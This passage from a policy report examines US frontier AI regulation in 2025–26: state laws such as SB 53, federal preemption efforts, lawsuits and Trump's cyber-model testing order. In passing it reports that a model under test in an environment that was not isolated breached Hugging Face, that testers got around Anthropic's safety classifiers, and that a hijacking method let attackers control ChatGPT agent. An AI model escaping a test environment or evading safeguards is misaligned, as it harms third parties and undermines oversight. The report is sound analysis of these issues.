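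Newsom's office replied to critics that he had designed SB 53 to be updated. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of frontier models and their developers. Legislators would have to take up the definition of an incident themselves. Since New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's, their shorter deadlines probably would not have helped with this attack.

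OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants California's law strengthened. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked for a requirement that developers monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

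### Enforcement so far

Cal OES has opened an online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, but the public cannot tell how many it has received. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the first anonymised overview is due on 1 January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". By late November 2026 neither Cal OES nor the attorney general appeared to have announced a fine under SB 53, and New York and Illinois could not yet enforce their own laws.

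State officials have instead used laws that are not specific to AI. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues in other states wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was isolated. They demanded that the company stop such tests until it showed it could run them in a controlled and responsible way, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*. The demand was not binding, but later that month the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a binding subpoena as part of an investigation under the state's consumer protection laws.

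California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served his own subpoena on OpenAI around the end of the month (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He had joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI developers, so he evidently did not think state law was enough.

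On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* names two grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and does not mention a claim for penalties under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

Bonta's case relies partly on OpenAI's own warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had chosen to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. He also noted that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If a court accepts this argument, a developer that discloses a danger will find it harder to claim later that it could not have foreseen the harm. That gives developers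 a reason to act on the dangers they disclose, but it may also tempt them to disclose no more than the law requires.

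## How has the administration tried to block state AI laws?

While California, New York and Illinois were working on their frontier-model laws, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress declined twice in 2025 to ban state AI regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing several federal agencies to act against state AI laws, but a year later they had carried out only part of it.

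### Why preemption normally needs an act of Congress

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also infer preemption if Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one.

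A federal agency can preempt state law through a regulation, but only if Congress gave it power over the subject. An executive order that just instructs agencies does not preempt state law. But headlines in December 2025 reported that Trump had blocked state AI laws, and Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) called this reporting a failure of basic civics. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the President has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

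The administration's own deregulation makes preemption harder. There is no federal statute on frontier models and Biden's reporting requirement is gone, so a developer arguing in court that SB 53 conflicts with federal law would have hardly any federal law to cite. The federal government can sometimes preempt state law by deciding that an activity should stay unregulated, but this also requires authority from Congress.

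### The ten-year moratorium

The House of Representatives passed its version of the 2025 budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no if she had.

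Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority. Under Senate rules, reconciliation bills can't include provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a plain ban on state AI laws would probably have failed that test. So Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His version added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund for internet connections. A state that took any of the new money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years.

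If the 56 states and territories in the program split $500 million equally, each would get about $9 million. California could easily have given that up to keep its laws. But opponents warned that the wording might also put a state's share of the original $42.45 billion at risk, which would have been much harder to give up.

Cruz, Sacks, Lutnick and several large technology companies supported the moratorium, citing the race with China. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and Amodei opposed it.

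Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would block state laws that protect children and artists, such as Tennessee's 2024 law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium that exempted some of these laws, but she abandoned the deal a day later because she thought its protections were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to strike the moratorium. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

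The margin makes the opposition look larger than it was, because supporters of preemption such as Cruz joined the majority once the deal collapsed. Still, the vote ended the momentum for preemption in Congress, according to WLF (2026), a commentary by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market law group.

### The Action Plan and the defence bill

Three weeks after the vote, the administration again tried to use federal funding to influence state AI laws, this time through its AI Action Plan. It directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and to avoid giving those funds to states whose "burdensome" rules might waste them. It also said it would not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but did not define either term.

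The Plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, whether state AI rules interfered with its work. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for State AI Regulation* describes this as a hint that the administration might claim preemption through the FCC. The firm notes that the limits of the FCC's power over states have long been disputed. In 2016, an appeals court overturned the FCC's attempt to preempt North Carolina and Tennessee laws restricting city-owned broadband networks.

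In November 2025 Republican leaders in the House looked at adding preemption of state AI laws to the defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. Trump supported the idea in a post saying that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Thirty-six state attorneys general objected, as did some Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida. Opponents complained that Congress would remove state rules without agreeing on a federal standard to replace them. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that the defence bill was not the right place for the measure, and the bill passed without it.

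### What Trump ordered in December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. In its opening section, he complains that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for startups, that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulate beyond the state's borders. He says that a national standard should replace conflicting state laws, and that until one exists, his administration must "check the most onerous and excessive laws".

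The operative sections assign these tasks:

| Section | Task | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Justice Department: create a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January, then merged into a broader task force in October |
| 4 | Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | No list by 22 June, and apparently none since |
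| 5(a) | Commerce Department: bar states with listed laws from some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | No guidance by 30 September |
| 5(b) | All agencies: consider similar conditions on other grants | None | No such conditions reported by June |
| 6 | FCC: consider a federal reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | Waiting for the list |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July, not final by late November |
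| 8 | White House advisers: propose a law to Congress | None | Published on 20 March, but Congress has not passed a law |

Much of the scheme depended on Commerce's list, which would supply targets for the task force, determine which states lost broadband money and start the FCC's 90-day period. Trump told the department to include, at a minimum, laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution.

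When the March deadline passed, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) said the agencies had tough assignments on a tight timeline, because they had to devise novel policies that would survive in court. It also reported that the White House was calling legislators in Republican states to ask for changes to AI bills it disliked. Such calls need no legal authority, but they are unlikely to sway Democratic governors such as Newsom, Hochul and Pritzker.

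Trump asked the FCC only for a proceeding to decide whether to adopt a disclosure standard, which he described as a way to preempt conflicting state laws. The standard could therefore have been stricter or weaker than SB 53. It could also have restored some of the federal reporting that he ended in January 2025.

Under the order, the proposal to Congress may not call for preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on a state's own purchase and use of AI, or on computing and data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Trump's advisers may exempt other topics. These exceptions limit only the proposal, so the task force may still sue over a child-safety law, and Commerce may still list one.

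In its four-page National Policy Framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Axios describes the framework as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan, and EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Members of Congress have since written several bills with narrower preemption, but none has become law.

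### Broadband money that no state can spend

The order targets BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after states have paid for new connections. About $21 billion remains, half of the program's budget, which gives the federal government far more leverage than the $500 million in the Senate's moratorium. States had hoped to spend the money on job training, telehealth, technical help for rural businesses and similar programs. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that New Hampshire received $18.6 million for construction in 2025 and has nearly $200 million left.

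The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce agency that runs the program, postponed its guidance five days before the deadline, saying it needed more time to review comments. In September it let states use some of the money for another round of construction. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reports that rules for the remaining money were still to come and would have to specify which states were ineligible because of "onerous" AI laws.

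By the end of September the agency had still not issued those rules. Six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, urged it to do so promptly. The delay affects every state, including those that have never regulated AI, because none knows how it may use the non-deployment money. The delay could still deter a legislature from passing an AI law while the list is open. But the threat did not stop New York and Illinois, which completed their frontier laws during the delay.

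### The case against Colorado

The Justice Department made more progress in court. Its first target was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which concerned discrimination rather than dangerous capabilities. The law covered "high-risk" systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education and health care. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and companies that used the systems had to assess the systems' effects every year. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

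xAI sued on 9 April. It argued that the law would force it to redesign, retrain or constrain its Grok model to match the state's view of fairness, in violation of the First Amendment. It also argued that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states, because the law applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

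On 24 April the department joined the suit with its own complaint, based on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's definition of discrimination included unintended effects on protected groups, but exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The department argued that the state was therefore requiring companies to discriminate by race, sex and religion. According to *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI in effort to block Colorado AI* (Prentzel, 2026), its lawyers also said the law endangered America's position as "the global AI leader". Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle as diversity fight heats* reports that Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the department's Civil Rights Division, called the complaint the department's first constitutional challenge in an AI case.

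Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement. WLF counts this as the task force's first victory, but the judge never decided whether the law was constitutional. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement based on notifying the people affected. EPIC said it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

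It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed to this. Polis had signed the original law reluctantly, warning legislators that it might hamper innovation, so he already had reason to replace it. The federal intervention probably strengthened his position and made the state less willing to defend a law it was already rewriting.

The administration continued to use the repealed law as its main example. On 1 July, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its policy statement, and the proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

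In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a federal judge was considering whether to suspend the ban. Broadband Breakfast's coverage in late November suggested that courts had not yet ruled on the task force's or the FTC's legal theories.

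By then Attorney General Todd Blanche had folded the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force with a memorandum of 13 October. The old unit's "sole responsibility" was to challenge state laws, whereas the new one mainly coordinates cases against foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. The new task force took over the old unit's open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. ExecutiveGov's list of members does not include the Civil Rights Division, whose head announced the Colorado intervention. This suggests that state AI laws have become a lower priority, though the department can still sue over them.

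### No federal challenge to SB 53 so far

Axios reported on 24 April 2026 that the Commerce Department had not completed or announced its evaluation, and WLF reported the same on 22 June. Some online accounts claim that the department published a list in March that named SB 53, but they are wrong. The Justice Department does not appear to have challenged SB 53 in court.

A frontier safety law could still be added to the list. In February, Republican Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York asked Lutnick to include New York's RAISE Act along with Colorado's law, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Trump's instruction to look for unconstitutional disclosure requirements also fits laws like SB 53 more closely than his complaint about biased outputs does.

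A suit against California's SB 53 would be harder to bring than the one in Colorado. WLF notes that the department relied on a private plaintiff in Colorado and would face greater obstacles suing on its own. SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of companies, most of which already publish safety frameworks and system cards. A company that sued to avoid publishing them would attract bad publicity. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI now wants California to strengthen it. The department's equal-protection claim would not help, because SB 53 does not address race or sex.

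### The legal theories and their weak points

The administration's interstate-commerce argument rests on Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce between states. Courts infer from this power that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states. Courts can also strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The argument seems to fit AI because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and cannot cheaply build a separate one for each state.

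But the Supreme Court made the argument harder to make in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. It rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold in the state comes from elsewhere. The Court held that a state law is not almost automatically invalid just because it affects business in other states. SB 53 is also easier to defend than a law that changes a model's answers, because a developer can publish a safety framework for California without changing the model it sells in Texas.

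The First Amendment is a more serious threat to disclosure laws because it limits a government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California sided with X, Musk's social network, in its challenge to a state law that made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The court found that these reports were probably compelled speech on controversial subjects.

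Defenders of SB 53 can argue that states may require businesses to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about their products. Test results and incident reports fit that description fairly well. A requirement that a company disclose its judgement that its model poses a catastrophic risk is easier to challenge, because experts disagree about such risks. A court could therefore uphold the duty to report incidents and strike down part of the duty to publish risk assessments.

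The broadband condition raises a different problem. Congress may attach conditions to the money it gives states, but they must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending, and the threatened loss must not be so large that a state has no real choice. An agency can add only the conditions that Congress allows. The 2021 infrastructure law that created BEAD was about internet access, not AI rules. Trump seems to have anticipated the objection, because he told Commerce to explain how fragmented AI laws threaten broadband projects, and to withhold money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

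The Senate's vote on the moratorium makes that explanation less convincing. Cruz's version would have had Congress approve much the same bargain, broadband money in return for not enforcing AI laws, and the Senate removed it. Since *Youngstown*, courts have treated a President's power as weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. The vote is not conclusive, because judges are reluctant to read much into a failed proposal, but it would make it awkward for the government to argue that Congress had already allowed the condition in 2021.

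The administration argues that the FTC Act already overrides some state laws. It reasons that if a state makes a developer alter an AI model's truthful answer, the altered answer deceives the user and violates the Act's ban on deception. Under the FTC's proposed statement, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with the federal scheme.

EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only explains how an agency interprets the law, and courts need not follow it. A company could presumably also avoid the claimed conflict by telling users when it has altered an answer to satisfy the state, since Mondaq describes the FTC's target as the undisclosed steering of outputs. The preemption argument is even weaker against SB 53, which does not require developers to change a model's answers and itself forbids materially false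 statements about catastrophic risk.

### Arguments for and against one national rule

The case for a single rule is strongest for laws on how companies build models. If California had required a kill switch, as the bill Newsom vetoed would have done, users in Texas would probably have received the same altered model without a say in the law. The federal government also has classified intelligence and testers with security clearances, which state emergency offices and attorneys general generally lack. These arguments apply less to laws on how people use AI, because a state can regulate an insurer's use of a model without affecting how the developer trains it.

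The complaint about 50 conflicting regimes is weaker for frontier safety laws. The three existing laws are so similar that a developer that reported every incident within 24 hours would meet all their deadlines. Startups too small for these laws' main duties to apply may still face other state AI laws, such as those on chatbots or hiring. The burden would grow if more states passed laws that differed from these three. States have been legislating faster since Trump's order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

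Opponents of preemption object mainly that it could block state AI laws before a federal law replaces them. Under the moratorium, a state that took the federal money would have had to leave its AI laws unenforced until 2035, even if Congress had not passed a federal law by then. If the administration persuaded a court to strike down SB 53 now, nobody would have to publish a safety framework until New York's law took effect in January, and that law would be open to the same challenge. The administration can answer that it is targeting only the most onerous state laws in the meantime, but it has not published the list identifying them.

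Preempting state laws before Congress passes a federal standard could also weaken companies' support for one. Companies that must follow several state laws have a reason to accept a federal standard in return for relief from them, but they would have less reason to support any standard if they already had that relief. Supporters of early preemption can reply that Congress might take years to act, and that companies would have to pay to comply with differing state laws in the meantime.

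The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* treats state laws as a starting point for a federal framework because they show what kinds of rules Americans want. Congress can also set a national minimum without replacing state laws that go further, as it often does in environmental law.

In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to require AI developers to conduct safety tests and report incidents, and to ban federal preemption of state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Even some companies have become warier of preemption. Anthropic prefers a single federal standard, but it argued in 2026 that courts should read any preemption clause narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states.

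## What did Washington do when developers reported dangerous capabilities?

No federal rule obliged AI developers to report dangerous capabilities after January 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI kept reporting them. Four of their disclosures between May 2025 and April 2026 tested whether federal officials were willing to respond. Officials hardly reacted in public to the first three. The fourth concerned a model that could find and exploit flaws in software, and Trump signed an executive order on such models eight weeks later.

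### The biology warnings of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the strictest safeguards it had used, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its safety policy requires these safeguards for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could do this, though it had not concluded that it could. In one trial, the company asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

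The company added classifiers, AI models that screen prompts and replies in real time and block help with such weapons. To make the weights harder to steal, it required two people to approve access to them and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

Before releasing the model, Anthropic gave it to the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart, and both tested it for weapons, cyber and autonomous capabilities. In September 2025 the company added that both institutes had found ways around its classifiers when testing them, which led it to redesign part of the system.

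Beyond this testing, no federal agency appears to have responded publicly to the disclosure, though officials may have done so privately. On the day Anthropic released the model, the House passed the budget bill with the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Twelve days later, Lutnick renamed the institute. Anthropic's warning evidently did not change federal plans, though neither step was a reply to the company.

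OpenAI issued a similar warning on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web, runs code and completes tasks for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rank dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and had chosen the rating as a precaution. It trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and added two layers of monitoring, in which a fast classifier flags conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model checks whether a reply is dangerous.

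CAISI also tested the agent. OpenAI later reported that CAISI had found two security flaws that, combined with a method of hijacking the agent, would have let an attacker control the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that voluntary testing can improve a product, although the flaws did not involve biology.

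Six days after the launch, the White House published the AI Action Plan, which proposed testing models for biological risks and enforcing the screening of DNA orders. The proposals addressed the danger OpenAI had described, but Trump had ordered the plan in January, and no public evidence connects the proposals to OpenAI's rating.

Officials could defend their restraint in both cases because the companies had described their ratings as precautions and had put safeguards in place before release. Even a regulator with the power to halt a model might have allowed both releases. However, the companies had chosen the safeguards themselves, and no federal rule required a competitor whose model had the same abilities to match those safeguards or even test for the abilities.

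### A cyber warning in February 2026

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a "High" model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI again called the rating a precaution. It monitored accounts for signs of misuse, asked people who wanted the model for advanced security work to verify their identity, and set aside $10 million in credits for defenders.

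No federal order, investigation or public statement about the model appears to have followed. CAISI may have tested it under its confidential agreement with OpenAI.

The best-known public challenge relied on state law because there was no federal duty to cite. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. It argued that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for a model at this level. OpenAI disputed this reading of its framework.

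### Why Claude Mythos got a different reception

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could often write working exploits for them. It gave access to a few dozen organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix that software before other developers had equally capable models. Anthropic also said it had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with federal officials.

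This time senior officials reacted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell reportedly called the heads of large banks to a meeting about the cyber risks. In early May, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order that would have companies and agencies jointly create a formal review of new models. Techzine's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI allow the government to test AI models* calls this a clear change of course for a White House that had largely left AI to the market. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the proposed review would be mandatory, and reports cited Mythos as the catalyst.

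According to NIST, CAISI's 5 May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified environments. This matters for cyber tests that draw on secret intelligence.

The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lower its safeguards on autonomous weapons, a designation a federal judge later called "Orwellian". Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools over six months. Officials distrusted the company but still took its warning about Mythos seriously, which is evidence that their suspicion of developers' motives would not lead them to ignore every warning.

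The nature of the danger probably helped, because the risk was demonstrable in Lutnick's sense, threatened the government's own networks, and did not depend on a hypothetical novice with a laboratory. Anthropic had held back a product it could have sold widely, which made the warning harder to dismiss as advertising, though a sceptic could answer that scarcity creates demand.

By June, Republicans in Congress were using similar language. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a one-page members' summary of Trump's order, describes models that can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and run complex cyber operations with minimal human input.

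### The order Trump refused to sign in May

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May 2026. He cancelled the ceremony when technology executives were already at the White House for it, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block. Politico published a leaked draft of the order the next day.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that Trump said he did not want the federal government to slow down innovation. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks also reportedly lobbied by telephone. The White House did not confirm the reports, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing* (2026), a compliance newsletter, so it is uncertain how much the calls mattered.

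Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that its text was nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners, while the final order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The final order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies in charge must consult.

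If Trump objected to delay, cutting the maximum by two-thirds partly met his objection. But the review was voluntary in the draft too, so a developer in a hurry could have declined it under either version. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a critic of the order who had expected much larger concessions after Trump's remarks in May. The critic considered the signing a fairly major win for administration officials who worry about safety and a significant loss for Sacks's side.

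### What the June order provides

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about defending computer networks. Section 2 gives agencies 30 days for most of its tasks, such as hardening federal systems and setting up a clearinghouse where government and industry can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Section 3 contains the rules on new models, which agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to carry out.

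Section 3 puts the Treasury, the Department of War (Trump's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security in charge. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acts through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The three departments must develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials.

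The three departments must also design a voluntary framework with developers that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The government must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property while it has access.

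Under the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give a covered model to selected banks and software companies on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could start testing it on 1 September, two months before public release. Because the order says "up to" 30 days, a developer that offered access for only two days would also comply.

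A covered model can be useful as well as dangerous, because the same skill that helps attackers break into computer systems helps defenders protect them. The order is meant to give defenders a head start. Section 2 also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this the most important clause in the order because it rules out a Food and Drug Administration for AI. The paper also argues that a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order.

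| | Biden's order of October 2023 | Trump's order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What brings a model under it** | More than 10^26 training operations, as an interim measure | The result of a classified test of cyber capability |
| **Who decides** | The developer, by counting operations | The director of the NSA |
| **What the developer does** | Must report its training, security measures and test results | May give the government access for up to 30 days |
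| **Dangers covered** | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying, among others | Cyberattacks |
| **Statute cited for the duty** | Defense Production Act | None, because there is no duty |
| **Power to halt a model** | None | None |

The centre is right that capability tests are a better guide to danger than the size of a training run. A small model can be good at hacking and still fall below Biden's interim threshold. But developers can decline Trump's invitation, and they could not lawfully have ignored Biden's requirement.

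Choosing the NSA also moved authority away from the civilian testers. Section 3 does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role and is not on the list of officials whom the NSA's director must consult before designating a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), stresses that an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body makes the final decision. A practical argument for this is that the NSA knows more about breaking into computers than anyone in the civilian government.

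The drawback is that the test is secret. Officials can reasonably argue that publishing it would show attackers how to measure and improve their own tools, but secrecy means that developers have to ask the NSA where their models stand. The European Union publishes its criteria for classifying AI systems, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out, so developers there can work this out in advance. The critic on LessWrong adds that most employees of AI companies lack security clearances, so few of the people who build a model could learn how the government judges it.

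The NSA also sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the process who has the expertise to catch an error. She proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which hold clearances and do not depend on developers' money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. She concedes that another layer would cost money and add time, which Trump complained about in May.

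### The framework without a public text

An official said the administration finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August, White House staff showed it to companies at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it, so participants had to rely largely on memory. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) appeared on the legal site Lawfare.

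Most of what is publicly known comes from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. In a second article, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, one source described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

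During the review, the framework would reportedly require developers to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies would take part. These officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix what the testers find.

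The framework excludes open models altogether and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This fits the Action Plan's support for open weights. The exclusion is hard to justify as a security measure, because nobody can recall published weights if a dangerous capability is discovered later.

There is no official list of the companies that joined. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those at the August meeting, along with smaller firms. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds Google and describes all six as participants in the process. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also commented on a draft, according to The Next Web. But attending a meeting or commenting on a draft does not commit a company to hand over its next model, and neither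 the government nor the companies have to say who participated.

The government has not named the models it tested under the framework either. The clearest public evidence of testing comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in September that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Before the framework existed, officials had worked with Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and with OpenAI on GPT-5.6, and Google said it had given officials early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror these reviews, so it may have formalised existing practice more than changed it.

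Meanwhile, CAISI stopped publishing reports. Administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. That would explain the halt Congress began asking about in August, and it suggests the centre stopped because its superiors decided it should, rather than because its budget was small.

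The secrecy drew criticism from groups that rarely agree about regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn the criteria, the participants or the reasons for any outcome. In practice, smaller developers that missed the briefing cannot easily decide whether to join a process they have not seen.

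### What happens after an alarming result

Under the order, a model that scores high on the NSA's test of hacking ability is "covered", and its developer may then share it with the government and help choose its first users. Section 3 contains no second threshold above which a model is too dangerous to release.

Officials who received an alarming result could still share it with the developer, warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, and use the clearinghouse to repair the flaws the model had found before anyone else could exploit them. They could also ask the developer to delay the release or to start with a small group of trusted users. The developer could refuse and release the model to everyone the next day without violating the order.

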